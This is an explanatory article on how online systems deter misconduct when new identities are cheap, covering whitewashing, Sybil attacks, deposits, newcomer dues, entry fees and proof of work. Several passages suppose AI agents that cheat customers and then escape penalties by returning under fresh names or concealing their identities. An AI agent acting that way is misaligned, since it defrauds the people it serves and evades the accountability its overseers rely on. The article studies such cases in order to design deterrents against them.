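# Punishing misbehaving agents when new identities are cheap: whitewashing, deposits and persistent credentials

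## What does a penalty need before it can deter anyone?

Many online systems punish misconduct by acting on an identity, as when a marketplace closes a seller's account or a forum bans a username. How much this hurts the person behind the identity depends on what they lose with it, which may be almost nothing if a replacement is free. Economists and computer scientists took up this problem around 2000, when auction sites and file-sharing networks began bringing large numbers of strangers together. It has returned with blockchains and with AI agents that sell services and take payments themselves.

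Catching the culprit does not by itself solve the problem. Blockchains illustrate this well because the evidence can be almost perfect. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers, called replicas, keep consistent, in many designs by voting. Each replica signs its votes with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines what those signatures reveal after an attack. Suppose there are 100 replicas and a decision needs 67 votes. If two contradictory decisions from the same round both carry 67 valid signatures, at least 67 + 67 − 100 = 34 replicas voted for both, and an honest replica votes only once a round. An outsider can use the two sets of signatures to prove that those 34 misbehaved, without trusting any replica. When an attack spans several rounds, the culprits are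 harder to identify. Some designs still expose 34 of them, provided no more than 66 replicas misbehaved, while others that differ only in small implementation details expose none.

Such a proof shows that 34 keys signed contradictory messages. It doesn't show whether 34 organisations held those keys or only one, or whether the holder will generate a 35th key that evening. A company running its own replicas has a list of who operates which machine, but a network open to anyone does not. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) describes participants in open networks as unknown players who may each use many identifiers and may come and go at will. It argues that an open network therefore generally has to measure a participant's size by something scarce, such as computing power or currency locked in the system. A penalty based on a "certificate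 of guilt", the paper's term for this kind of proof, can then apply to that scarce resource as well as to an identifier.

### Identities, operators and two kinds of abuse

An identity here means the name, account or key under which a participant acts and its record is kept. The operator is the person or organisation that runs one or more identities and gains from what they do. To deter misbehaviour, a penalty applied to an identity must influence its operator.

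*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) makes a related distinction between the "protocol identity" and "economic identity" of AI agents that do business over a blockchain. A permanent token that carries an agent's ratings from job to job gives it a protocol identity. The agent has an economic identity only if someone who can bear the consequences stands persistently behind the token, which the token does not guarantee.

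Whitewashing, one of two abuses that exploit the gap, means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells the case of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. The group found her out and drove her away. She then joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which banned her too, and later another group, where she claimed to be dying of AIDS.

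In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by running many identities at the same time, usually to gain more votes, more ratings or a larger share of the tasks that a system hands out. ENISA's *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), a paper from the European Union's network security agency, lists Sybil attacks and whitewashing as separate threats. Whitewashers are escaping a bad record, which a Sybil attacker may not have, and they need only one name at a time. A limit on simultaneous accounts therefore does little against them, because they retire each name before taking up the next.

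The two can combine, though. An operator that has built up a few spare identities in good standing can give one up and move its business to another without looking like a newcomer.

### Why an open system cannot simply count its participants

The obvious remedy is to allow each party only one identity. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), the Microsoft Research paper that gave the attack its name, examines whether a system can enforce this without a central authority. It assumes favorable conditions, in which every message arrives and nobody can forge a signature. An identity there can be as simple as a fingerprint computed from a public key. Such an identity is persistent and impossible to steal, but a computer can produce as many as its owner likes.

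Without an authority, a participant can check newcomers itself or rely on names it has already accepted. To check them directly, it sets a task that two parties could perform but one could not, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. Douceur found that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten parties, and that there is no limit on the number of names if the tests take place at different times, since the attacker can solve one puzzle, free its computer and solve the next under another name.

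Letting accepted names vouch for new ones does not fix the weaknesses in the tests. If any three accepted names can admit a fourth, an attacker that gets three names past the tests can admit as many more as it wants. Even a weak attacker can benefit if honest participants run their tests at different hours, by showing one name to some of them and another name to others.

To keep Sybil identities out, all participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test every identity at the same moment, and the number of vouches required would have to exceed the number of faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur held that no large network could meet these conditions, and it is hard to disagree. But his result only concerns telling parties apart. A puzzle that fails to do so can still make each new identity take computing time to create. Appointing an authority doesn't fully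 solve the problem either. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur proved that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely, but gave no method for the certifier to ensure one identity per party.

### The deterrence condition

If a system cannot count its participants, it can still try to make misconduct a bad bargain. Consider an operator with one identity in good standing, deciding whether to cheat once. Six quantities matter:

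- g, the gain from the misconduct;
- p, the chance that the system catches it and penalises the identity;
- B, the deposit, meaning money posted in advance that the operator forfeits for proven misconduct and otherwise gets back;
- V_good, the future value of an identity in good standing;
- V_new, the future value of a fresh one;
- c, the price of a fresh one, in money, time or computation.

An honest operator keeps V_good and eventually recovers B. A cheat pockets g, and with probability 1 − p keeps the rest as well. With probability p it loses both B and V_good, and then has a choice. It can buy a new identity, which is worth V_new − c to it, or it can leave and get nothing. It will take whichever is better, so the loss from punishment is B + V_good minus the larger of V_new − c and zero. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

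p × [B + V_good − max(V_new − c, 0)] ≥ g

The expression in square brackets is what the penalty actually takes away. The condition assumes that the operator weighs only expected gains against expected losses, which is not true of some of the people discussed below.

Suppose an operator gains 100 by cheating, an identity is worth 500 whether old or new, a new one costs 0.10, and there is no deposit. Suppose also that the system catches every cheat, so p = 1. If a banned operator cannot return, the ban costs it 500, so cheating for 100 is not worthwhile. If it can return, it can replace the lost identity for 0.10, so the ban costs it only that much.

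Detection is already perfect, so improving it would not help. If only half of cheats were caught and an agent could still return for ten cents, a deposit B would have to satisfy 0.5 × (B + 0.10) ≥ 100, which means at least 199.90. If agents could not return, catching half of cheats would deter them with no deposit at all, since 0.5 × 500 = 250, and catching one in five would be enough, since 0.2 × 500 = 100.

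Labour economists reached a condition of this form well before the web. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked why workers make an effort when their employer cannot watch them all the time. In their model, a worker does so only if q × (V_employed − V_unemployed) ≥ e, where q is the rate at which the firm catches shirkers, e is the disutility of effort, and the bracket is how much better off a worker is with a job than without one. If a fired worker could find an equivalent job at once, the bracket would be zero and everyone would shirk. Unemployment deters shirking because it makes finding a new job slow. The wage needed to prevent shirking includes a term divided by the unemployment rate, so it rises without limit as unemployment falls towards zero.

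Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed that all workers are identical, so dismissal carries no stigma and the next employer treats a fired worker like any other applicant. A whitewasher that changes its name is likewise treated like any other newcomer.

The worked example simplifies by holding g fixed, but a good reputation usually brings in more business and so more to steal. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the immediate payoff from cheating is (θ − κ_S) × v − κ_R, where v is the volume of business that the agent's reputation attracts, θ is the share of v that the agent could take, κ_S is the stake it would forfeit as a share of v, and κ_R is the cost of re-entering the market. With θ at 0.5 and κ_S at 0.2, an agent entrusted with 1,000 nets 300 before the cost of re-entry, and one entrusted with 10,000 nets 3,000. V_good also grows with reputation, so a better record does not always make cheating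 more tempting, but a flat deposit that deters a small agent may be far too small to deter a successful one.

### Which term each remedy changes

Feldman and Chuang observed in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005) that punishment in repeated dealings depends on traceable actions and permanent identities. The traceability of actions affects p. Most proposed remedies for cheap names change the terms in the bracket instead. The table applies each remedy separately to the example, with p at 0.5 and a new name costing 0.10 unless the remedy changes that price.

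| Remedy | Effect on the condition | What it takes to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer dues (worse treatment until an identity has built a record) | lowers V_new | a fresh identity worth no more than 300.10 |
| Entry fee | raises c | a price of at least 200 |
| Deposit | raises B | at least 199.90 |
| Persistent credential (one per party, with no replacement) | removes the option of returning | nothing further: the expected loss is 250 |
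| Attribution to the operator | makes the loss follow the operator to its next identity | nothing further, if attribution never fails |

Friedman and Resnick discussed the first four in their 2001 paper, though they mentioned deposits only in a footnote. A fee and a deposit are nearly equal in size, but different people bear them. Every newcomer, honest or not, pays the fee, and the same goes for dues. An honest participant gets the deposit back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime.

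Feldman and Chuang calculated the threshold for a fee on each name in a repeated game where players answer cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating. Whitewashers who take a new name every round cannot take over if the fee exceeds (T − R)/w, where T − R is the extra payoff from cheating a cooperative partner and w is the weight each player gives to the next round. With T = 5, R = 3 and w = 0.9, the threshold is about 2.2 per name.

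The drawback of a deposit, compared with a fee, is that someone must decide when to keep it. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees for this reason, since strangers on the internet often distrust any central judge. Shapiro and Stiglitz had raised the same problem with bonds posted by workers. An employer could falsely accuse a worker of shirking to keep the bond, and outsiders would have trouble telling who was right.

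### Deterring a party and keeping it out

A ban can also work without deterring anyone, by removing the offender. Criminologists and economists call this incapacitation, and Shavell (2014), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, shows how far it can differ from deterrence. In his model people live for two periods and may commit one crime in each. Suppose a crime is worth 10 to the criminal and a period in prison does him 20 of harm. If the chance of capture is below one in five, even a life sentence won't deter him. Suppose also that each crime does 100 of harm and each period of imprisonment costs the state 5. Locking a young offender up for life does him 40 of harm and costs the state 10, but it prevents a second crime whose harm exceeds his gain by 90, so it is worth doing however rarely the police catch anyone.

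In Shavell's model, prison deters people partly because they would lose what they could have gained from later crimes. By analogy, V_good should also include whatever the operator expected to earn by cheating again under the same online identity.

In the running example, a penalty can have one of the two effects without the other. If nobody can replace a banned credential and the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected loss is 50 against a gain of 100, so the ban does not deter, but it permanently removes every cheat the system catches. A deposit of 199.90 with a one-in-two chance of detection deters, but an operator that cheats anyway can return the next day. A ban on a ten-cent name with no deposit neither deters nor excludes.

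Exclusion matters most for participants whom the threat of a loss cannot deter. Friedman and Resnick allow for a small fraction of malicious players who enjoy seeing others suffer, and for ordinary people who hit the wrong key. The malicious players may value the harm more than any deposit the system could reasonably demand, and those who make mistakes did not choose to misbehave. A system can protect itself against determined vandals only by keeping them out, so it must prevent them from returning under new names.

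## How much cooperation survives when new names are free?

A system can keep offenders out only if it has some control over who gets a name, and many open systems have none. Their participants can still lower V_new, one term of the deterrence condition, by treating newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick worked out how much cooperation a community can sustain this way and how much it has to give up.

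### A game among strangers

Their model has M active players at any time. In each period the system pairs them at random, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player scores higher by defecting (cheating) whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

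At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players (the turnover) leave for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of new players replace them. With α = 0.1, a player stays for ten periods on average and does not know which will be its last. Players can look up everything a partner has done under its current name, but they cannot tell an old player with a new name from a real newcomer.

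Friedman and Resnick measure success by the average payoff per player per period, which is 1 if everybody always cooperates and 0 if nobody ever does. They also assume that a player has a small probability ε of doing the opposite of what it intended.

### Punishing the offender, or punishing everyone

Suppose first that names are fixed. Players can then follow a mild rule of cooperating with everyone except a player who broke the rule in the previous period. A player gains 1 by breaking the rule. With probability 1 − α, the offender is still around in the next period and its partner defects, leaving the offender 2 worse off. Players therefore do at least as well by following the rule when 2(1 − α) ≥ 1, so α can be as high as one half. Mistakes do little damage because each one leads to a single period of punishment. For α below 0.3 and ε below 0.1, the average payoff is at least 1 − 2ε.

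This rule fails when new names are free. An offender can defect, take a new name and meet a partner who cooperates, because the rule requires cooperation with newcomers. It can repeat this every period and earn a payoff of 2 each time.

Under collective punishment, a defector can't escape by taking a new name. Everyone cooperates until somebody defects, and from then on everyone defects forever, against newcomers as well as existing players. A would-be defector gains 1 now but loses 1 in every period it has left. It can expect (1 − α)/α such periods, so cooperating is again at least as good as defecting if α is at most one half.

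In theory this rule achieves full cooperation even with free names, but a single mistake, such as a typing error, ends cooperation for good. With any positive error rate, the long-run average payoff is therefore 0. A forgiving version, in which everyone defects for a few periods and then starts afresh, can work in a small group that rarely makes mistakes. But a group of 1,000 with an error rate of 1% would make about ten mistakes per period and have a period without any only about once in 23,000, so it would spend nearly all its time in punishment.

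### Paying dues

The remaining approach is to treat newcomers worse than veterans. Friedman and Resnick call their version "paying your dues". Veterans in good standing cooperate with each other, and newcomers cooperate with each other. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. A public random signal determines whether veterans defect against newcomers in a given period, and they keep their good standing when they follow it. A player who breaks the rule loses its standing, and everyone then defects against that name. The player therefore does best to drop the name and come back as a newcomer, even though veterans will sometimes defect against it again.

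How often veterans must collect follows from what a cheat would lose. Cheating gains a veteran 1. With probability 1 − α it is still there in the next period, now as a newcomer. If veterans collect dues in that period, it loses 2 when it meets a veteran (it gets −1 instead of 1) and loses 1 when it meets another newcomer (it gets 1, where as a veteran it would have taken 2). In a large population with few mistakes, a share α of its possible partners are newcomers, so the loss averages 2(1 − α) + α, or 2 − α. If veterans collect with probability q, cheating does not pay when

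q × (1 − α) × (2 − α) ≥ 1

The community wants the smallest q that satisfies this, because each collection is wasteful. When a veteran defects against a cooperating newcomer, the two share a total of 1 instead of 2. The chance that a given player is a veteran facing a newcomer is α(1 − α). Multiplying by the smallest sufficient q gives an average loss of α/(2 − α), which leaves each player with

1 − α/(2 − α)

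per period, against 1 with fixed names. The table works this out for several rates of turnover, ignoring the small losses from mistakes.

| Turnover α | Average stay, in periods | Share of periods in which veterans collect | Average payoff per period | Net loss per player over a whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 51% | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 58% | 0.947 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 69% | 0.889 | 0.56 |
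| 0.29 | 3.4 | 82% | 0.830 | 0.58 |

The last column barely changes. At α = 0.1, a newcomer loses about 1.05 in its first period and later recovers half of that by collecting dues from others, so the net loss per person is roughly half a unit whatever the turnover. Turnover changes only the number of periods over which that loss is spread.

Newcomers face dues outside the model too, though seldom as open cheating. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but sent goods to established buyers at once. Among traders of cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation had to send first and risk getting nothing back. Dues can also arise without an agreed rule. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, customers give less business to an agent with a short record than to one with the same score and a long record. An agent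 that returns under a new name therefore has to rebuild demand slowly, even if the name was free. This slow start amounts to newcomer dues, and honest beginners bear it too.

### Why no other rule does much better

It seems unfair to penalize true newcomers for what whitewashers might do, but Friedman and Resnick proved that the community can't target only those who have just misbehaved. If it could, it would lose almost nothing. For α below 0.3, in a large population with a small but persistent error rate, no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no single player gains by departing) gives an average payoff appreciably above 1 − α/(2 − α).

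The proof uses two ideas. First, veterans must, on average, expect to do sufficiently better than newcomers, or somebody would defect and return under a new name. Second, the way to create this gap with the smallest loss in total payoff is for veterans to defect against newcomers. Each such defection takes 2 from the newcomer and gives 1 to the veteran, so the total falls by 1. A defection between newcomers also reduces the total by 1, but it lowers newcomers' average payoff without raising veterans' payoffs. Any rule that does nearly as well as dues must therefore concentrate almost all its defections in meetings where a veteran cheats a newcomer. Letting newcomers start with small deals among themselves sounds kinder but reduces the total payoff more.

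Waiving dues when everyone has behaved well does little to deter cheating in a large population. If the community skipped dues after any period without a defection, a cheat would know that defecting would trigger dues for its own return. But in a large population somebody defects by mistake in nearly every period, so the waiver almost never applies. More generally, when many players make mistakes, one more defection hardly changes the total, so a rule based on the total gives any one player little reason not to defect.

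This argument holds only if the population is large relative to the error rate. If mistakes become rare enough while the population stays the same size, the forgiving form of collective punishment works and the bound no longer applies. Friedman and Resnick chose the large-population case because a busy website should expect at least one error per period. That seems right for the open systems considered here, though a closed group of a dozen firms might do better than the bound.

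The model also gives all players the same stakes. Friedman and Resnick point out that if some players gain much more from the system than others, the best level of dues will drive away those who gain little, while some others will still cheat regularly. They find the same weakness in entry fees and prefer names that each person can obtain only once, which would bring the payoff back to 1.

### When nobody keeps records

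Dues require a public record, since veterans must be able to prove their status. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, studied what happens without one. In their model, two players stay together until either leaves to find a new partner, who knows nothing about the past. They note that AI agents such as trading bots may be able to conceal their identities more easily than people can.

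In Berker and Conitzer's example, a pair can earn 4 each, 5 each or 8 each per round, depending on how far they cooperate. Cheating yields 11 in a 5-each round and 14 in an 8-each round. If pairs went straight to 8 each, a serial cheat could take 14 from one partner after another. A single opening round at 4 is not enough to prevent this, since a cheat could alternate 4 and 14 and average 9, more than the 8 from cooperating. With one round at 4 and one at 5 before the rounds at 8, a cheat gains 6 once but then loses (8 − 4) + (8 − 5) = 7 by repeating the opening with a new partner. Berker and Conitzer call the opening a hazing period, and they prove that the best stable plan always consists of a finite hazing period followed by the best available payoff forever, provided players care enough about the future.

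The waste is worse than in the dues model, because the cheat's innocent partner also has to start again. With a public record, a veteran whose partner cheats and vanishes keeps its own good reputation.

*Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) extends the analysis to plans in which the two partners act differently. The paper explains that in an ordinary repeated game a cheat cannot leave, so the threat of later punishment is enough and never has to be carried out. Partners who can leave could escape that punishment, so they have to take a loss at the start. The paper also finds that the least wasteful hazing may be unequal. In one of its games, one partner gets 5 and the other 50 in the opening round, and both earn 99 per round after that.

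### Whitewashers in file-sharing networks

File-sharing networks in the early 2000s were a natural place to study these ideas because users could join and rejoin freely, and many took files without offering any. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, a 2005 survey by Feldman and Chuang, reports measurements of the Gnutella network in which about 70% of users shared nothing in 2000 and 85% in 2005.

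Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated such a network in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*. In each round, every player requests a file from one player and receives a request from another. Getting a file adds 7 points to a player's score and providing one subtracts 1, so the average score per round is 6 if everyone helps and 0 if nobody does. By default there are 100 players. A third always help, a third never do, and a third are reciprocators, who help according to how much the requester has given relative to what it has taken. Players sometimes switch to a strategy that seems to earn more.

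In the whitewashing experiments, the players who never help take a new name after every transaction. The researchers compared three ways for reciprocators to treat strangers:

- Always helping strangers failed completely. Whitewashers lived off the reciprocators, and other players copied them.
- Never helping strangers worked well if everyone could see a shared record of who had helped whom. It failed when players knew only how others had treated them personally, because two reciprocators who had never met would refuse each other and then hold the refusal against each other. In further runs it failed even with a shared record if there were no unconditional helpers at the start to get cooperation going.
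- Adapting to recent strangers worked with both kinds of record, provided turnover was not too high.

An adaptive player helps the next stranger with a probability equal to the ratio of help strangers have given to help they have taken, with older events counting for less. With the simulation's settings, if the ratio is 1 and three strangers in a row take help without giving any, the probability falls to about 0.60. If the next stranger gives help, it rises to about 0.76. With a shared record, the adaptive policy did as well as never helping strangers until turnover reached about 10% of the population per round, when it did slightly worse.

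In their survey, Feldman and Chuang suggest that an adaptive policy might avoid the unnecessary part of the loss from penalising newcomers. It plausibly does so when the number of whitewashers varies, since players have no reason to be harsh when there are few. But the bound that Friedman and Resnick proved for large populations still applies. Once nearly all strangers are honest, adaptive players treat strangers generously, and a lone whitewasher among thousands hardly affects the ratio, so whitewashing becomes worthwhile again. The simulations are not a hard test of this, because by default no player tries a new strategy at random and each newcomer inherits the strategy of the player it replaces, so a strategy that has died out cannot come back.

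Members of a group can distort shared records by praising each other falsely, and when names are free, one user can invent the whole group. Feldman and colleagues countered this by having each player trust a report only to the extent that the reporter had helped that player, directly or through others. Cooperation then survived when a third of the population colluded.

They also simulated players who build a good record and then exploit it. When the others gave old good deeds full weight, cooperation thrived for about 600 rounds. Then one such player began exploiting its record, others noticed how well it was doing and copied it, and cooperation collapsed. Counting only recent behaviour prevented this, but it also means that a veteran's standing can never be worth much more than its last few transactions, which limits how much the threat of losing it can deter.

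### The cost of a badly designed record

Feldman and Chuang reached a more pessimistic result in 2005 with an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread from one generation to the next. In each pair, one player can help the other, at a cost c to itself and a benefit b to the recipient. Discriminators help anyone whose last recorded act was to help, and help strangers with probability p. Whitewashers never help and always appear as strangers. Discriminators can survive against whitewashers only if p is below one half. Once the whitewashers are gone, the discriminators' average payoff is p(b − c)/2, which is less than half of what full cooperation would give because p is below one half.

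Friedman and Resnick's figure of 0.947 looks far better, and much of the difference comes from how the record works. In their game, a veteran who defects against a newcomer as the rule requires stays in good standing. In the evolutionary model, any refusal to help spoils a player's record, even if the player was only being cautious with a stranger. The next player then refuses to help that player, so distrust of strangers ends up hurting veterans too. A system of newcomer dues should therefore keep records that distinguish justified refusals from cheating.

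The threshold of one half is less robust than the general pattern because it assumes that half of each type start with a good record. Feldman and Chuang note that if everyone starts with a good record, discriminators can sometimes win with p above one half, and that if nobody does, whitewashers always win.

### How turnover changes the result

The link between turnover and the loss from dues also appears in a quite different model. In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) gave each user a private level of generosity. Users contribute if their generosity exceeds the current burden of contributing, which falls as more people share it. They developed the model further in a 2006 journal version.

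In the model, the cost of contributing is 1 divided by the share of users who contribute. For example, suppose users' generosity is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is below 4, no level of contribution can sustain itself and the network collapses. With a maximum of 5, about 72% of users contribute, and with a maximum of 10, about 89% do. An operator can improve on this by giving free-riders slower service, but whitewashers avoid the penalty by rejoining unless every newcomer gets slower service for a while. The researchers found that this blanket penalty seriously harms performance only when turnover is high.

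This agrees with Friedman and Resnick. Each honest newcomer is harmed once, so the total harm depends on how many newcomers there are. This also suggests that a community can be rather unfriendly to new names if its membership is stable, but not if many newcomers keep arriving.

Turnover in these models is measured per interaction, not by calendar time. Feldman, Lai and colleagues cite file-sharing networks with more than 100,000 simultaneous users and sessions that average only minutes. If a user completes 50 transactions in a session, α is about 0.02 and dues are a small burden. A user who makes one purchase a year has a long membership but may never reach a second or third interaction.

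Longer stays do not help under every kind of record, and in Feldman and Chuang's evolutionary model they favour the whitewashers. Discriminators give up some payoff to help strangers in every round, while their advantage from recognising each other shrinks over time. With b = 10, c = 1, a population that is 90% discriminators, and a 90% chance of knowing a discriminator's record, by their formula, discriminators win if they help strangers less than 43% of the time when a generation lasts two rounds on average, 39% when it lasts ten, and 19% when it lasts a hundred.

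*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2024) studies players who can delete single entries from their records, as a restaurant might by paying a customer to take down a bad review. Players with very short expected lives have no reason to cooperate, but players with very long ones almost never cooperate either. They can always delete today's bad mark, so their prospects never get worse. They therefore cooperate only while it improves their standing, and in a long life most of them reach a point where they have nothing left to gain. Some cooperation is possible for lives of medium length, but only if players gain less by cheating a partner who cheats than by cheating one who cooperates. In Friedman and Resnick's game the gain is 1 either way, so by Pei's results no cooperation would survive there in any equilibrium that remains stable when players are slightly unsure of each other's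 payoffs. Letting players edit their records can thus harm cooperation more than letting them take new names, because a player who takes a new name loses its good marks along with the bad.

### Members that last for one task

Friedman and Resnick's bound applies only up to α = 0.3, an average stay of a little over three periods. By simple arithmetic, dues can deter cheating only if (1 − α)(2 − α) is at least 1, which limits α to about 0.38, or an average stay of about 2.6 periods. Above that limit, a player gains by cheating even if veterans collect dues every time. Dues that last for several periods might raise the limit, but Friedman and Resnick did not analyse them. With fixed names, the punishments described earlier work up to α = 0.5.

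If everyone leaves after one game, α is 1. All players are newcomers, there are no veterans to collect dues, and everyone defects. The formula 1 − α/(2 − α) also gives 0 when α is 1, but this is no evidence that it holds between 0.3 and 1.

Permanent names would not help a population whose players never return, because such players lose nothing when their names are ruined. A record can matter only if a player has at least two interactions. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) studies players who interact once when young and once when old, with a one-bit record connecting the two interactions. A threat about future treatment can affect only what they do when young. Friedman and Resnick avoid the problem of the last interaction by assuming that players cannot foresee it, which is doubtful for a participant created to do a fixed job.

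The case is different if each name lasts for one task but the operator behind it stays for thousands, as when a company starts a new software agent for every job. The operator then has future business to lose, but nobody can connect it to the agent's conduct. Since every name is new, customers must either trust nobody or trust new names and attract whitewashers. Friedman and Resnick's proofs don't cover this case, because their players can choose to keep a name and have good reason to do so once veterans get better treatment. Their reasoning does suggest attaching the record to whatever lasts longest, which here is the operator. If an operator carried one record through 1,000 tasks, its turnover would be 0.001, and by their formula newcomer dues would reduce the payoff from full cooperation by only about 0.05%. That figure assumes equal stakes in every task, since an operator could otherwise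 build a good record on 999 small jobs and then cheat on a large one.

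## Can a price on new names replace exclusion?

Newcomer dues make a fresh name unattractive because veterans treat its holder badly. An entry fee puts the cost on the name itself, so everyone can cooperate with newcomers as soon as they have paid. In the deterrence condition this fee is c. If there is no deposit, and a fresh name is otherwise worth as much as an old one, the condition reduces to

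p × c ≥ g

as long as the fee is below what the name is worth. A system that catches half of all offences therefore needs a fee of at least twice what each offence earns.

### Who gets the money

Friedman and Resnick point out that a money fee, unlike dues, need not reduce the total payoff, because somebody else receives what the newcomer pays. Suppose a community has 1,000 players, and in each period 100 of them leave and 100 newcomers pay 5 each to join. If the system shares the 500 equally, every player gets 0.50 per period and recovers its 5 over an average stay of ten periods. A whitewasher that buys a new name every period pays 5 each time and gets the same 0.50 as everyone else. With this turnover, dues would have reduced the community's total payoff by about 5%.

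But sharing out the money would lead some players to stay after losing interest, just to collect it, and a player who expects to stay for two periods would pay 5 and get back 1. The system could instead give the money to charity or keep it as profit. That still wastes nothing, but newcomers would no longer recover the fee, so people who would gain little from joining would stay away.

When newcomers must spend time instead of money to register, nobody receives what they give up. If registration takes an hour, 100 newcomers lose 100 hours. This may deter whitewashers just as well as a fee, but it causes a real loss to the community, as dues do.

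### One price for rich and poor

Even a fee that wastes nothing has to be the right size, and the same sum hurts some people more than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, turnover is 0.1, so a player who gets 1 per period expects about 10 over its whole stay. Poor players value a unit of money as much as a unit of payoff from the game, while wealthy players value it one hundredth as much.

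A poor player will pay at most 10 to join. At that fee, a wealthy player gains 1 by cheating and loses the equivalent of only 0.1 by replacing its ruined name. Deterring wealthy players from cheating would take a fee of about 111, since one cheater in ten leaves before needing another name, and no poor player would join at that price. If everyone were poor, a fee of 1.1 would be enough.

Friedman and Resnick say that charging people different prices for new names according to their wealth, as businesses often do with customers, won't work. The people running the system can't tell how rich a user is if they don't know who is behind the name.

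### Paying with computation

Computing time once looked like a substitute for monetary payment. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that senders compute a "pricing function" of each email before the recipient's software accepts it. The function must be moderately hard to compute, require no less work per message when many are sent, and be easy to check. For example, sending a message might take ten seconds of computing, and checking it a hundredth of a second.

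*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simpler scheme of this kind, now known as proof of work. The sender tries different strings until a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, produces an output that starts with a required number of zero bits. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but checking the result still takes a single calculation. Both schemes require work for messages, but a website can require the same work for a new account. Dwork and Naor acknowledged that the computation has no use except as a deterrent, so it wastes resources, as a slow registration form does.

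Honest senders have to solve the puzzles too. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. To make most spam unprofitable, the puzzle would have to limit a spammer's machine to 2,000 emails a day, or one every 43 seconds. That is 33 times the honest average, but spammers would buy machines that solve puzzles up to four times as fast. A puzzle hard enough to limit those machines could hold an ordinary computer to 500 emails a day, only about eight times the average.

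Spammers can also use other people's infected computers. Laurie and Clayton calculated that if spammers controlled a million of them, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require nearly six minutes of work per message. Each computer could then send at most about four times as many messages as the honest average.

Many honest people send far more email than average. In one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that between 0.6% and 1.6% sent more than these limits would allow in a day. When the limits applied hour by hour, the share rose to between 5% and 13%, because many people switch on a computer only shortly before they send their email. Unequal processing power thus creates the same problem as unequal wealth. According to a commentary on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, Dwork later agreed that hijacked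 machines made the original scheme unusable.

*Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) describes a system that shifts more of the work to attackers by giving newcomers harder puzzles when more names have joined recently. When few names are joining, each newcomer does about one unit of work. If an attacker adds 100 names for every honest newcomer, each name takes about 100 units, so the attacker does about 10,000 units of work for every 100 that the honest newcomer does. The honest newcomer's work is roughly the square root of the attacker's. All members must also solve an easy puzzle from time to time. To keep the analysis simple, the proof assumes that the attacker has at most one eighteenth of the computing power, but the system can tolerate a larger share.

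A price that rises with the rate of arrivals works well against a flood of Sybil identities, but a lone whitewasher hardly affects that rate, so it can return at the low price charged in quiet periods. Recurring fees are similarly limited. *A Review of Techniques to Mitigate Sybil Attacks* (2012) reports an economic analysis in which they deter Sybil attacks better than a single charge. But a whitewasher who pays monthly for one name at a time pays the same as an honest member, so deterring whitewashing requires a charge for changing names.

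Websites now use proof of work against AI crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) notes that the documentation of one such tool recommends combining it with stronger defences. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) propose a charge that suits AI agents better. A client must answer a question that is easy for a language model but not for a simple script. Eight models answered 96.5% of such questions correctly and used 1,647 tokens (short pieces of text) on average, which comes to about a sixth of a cent at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. This charge may well keep out scripts that would otherwise run almost for free, as Xu and Li intend, but it would not deter the operator of a banned AI agent.

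### The market price of a fake account

Most large platforms impose a kind of entry fee by sending a code to a phone number when someone opens an account. Honest users usually have a number already, so they pay nothing extra, which avoids much of Laurie and Clayton's objection. Someone who wants hundreds of accounts needs access to hundreds of numbers, but can buy that access on a grey market.

Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues measured this cost in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). Their Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the daily price of passing the phone check in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms, including social networks, shops, banks and at least one AI company. The researchers identified 17 sellers and ranked them by web traffic. The index uses four of the top ten at any one time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price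 of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). It records the price and the number of verifications on offer for each combination of country and platform, and larger stocks count for more in the averages (COTSI, *Methodology*).

The table applies the condition p × c ≥ g to some average prices for the year to July 2025. The last two columns show the most an offence can earn while the price of a replacement account still deters it.

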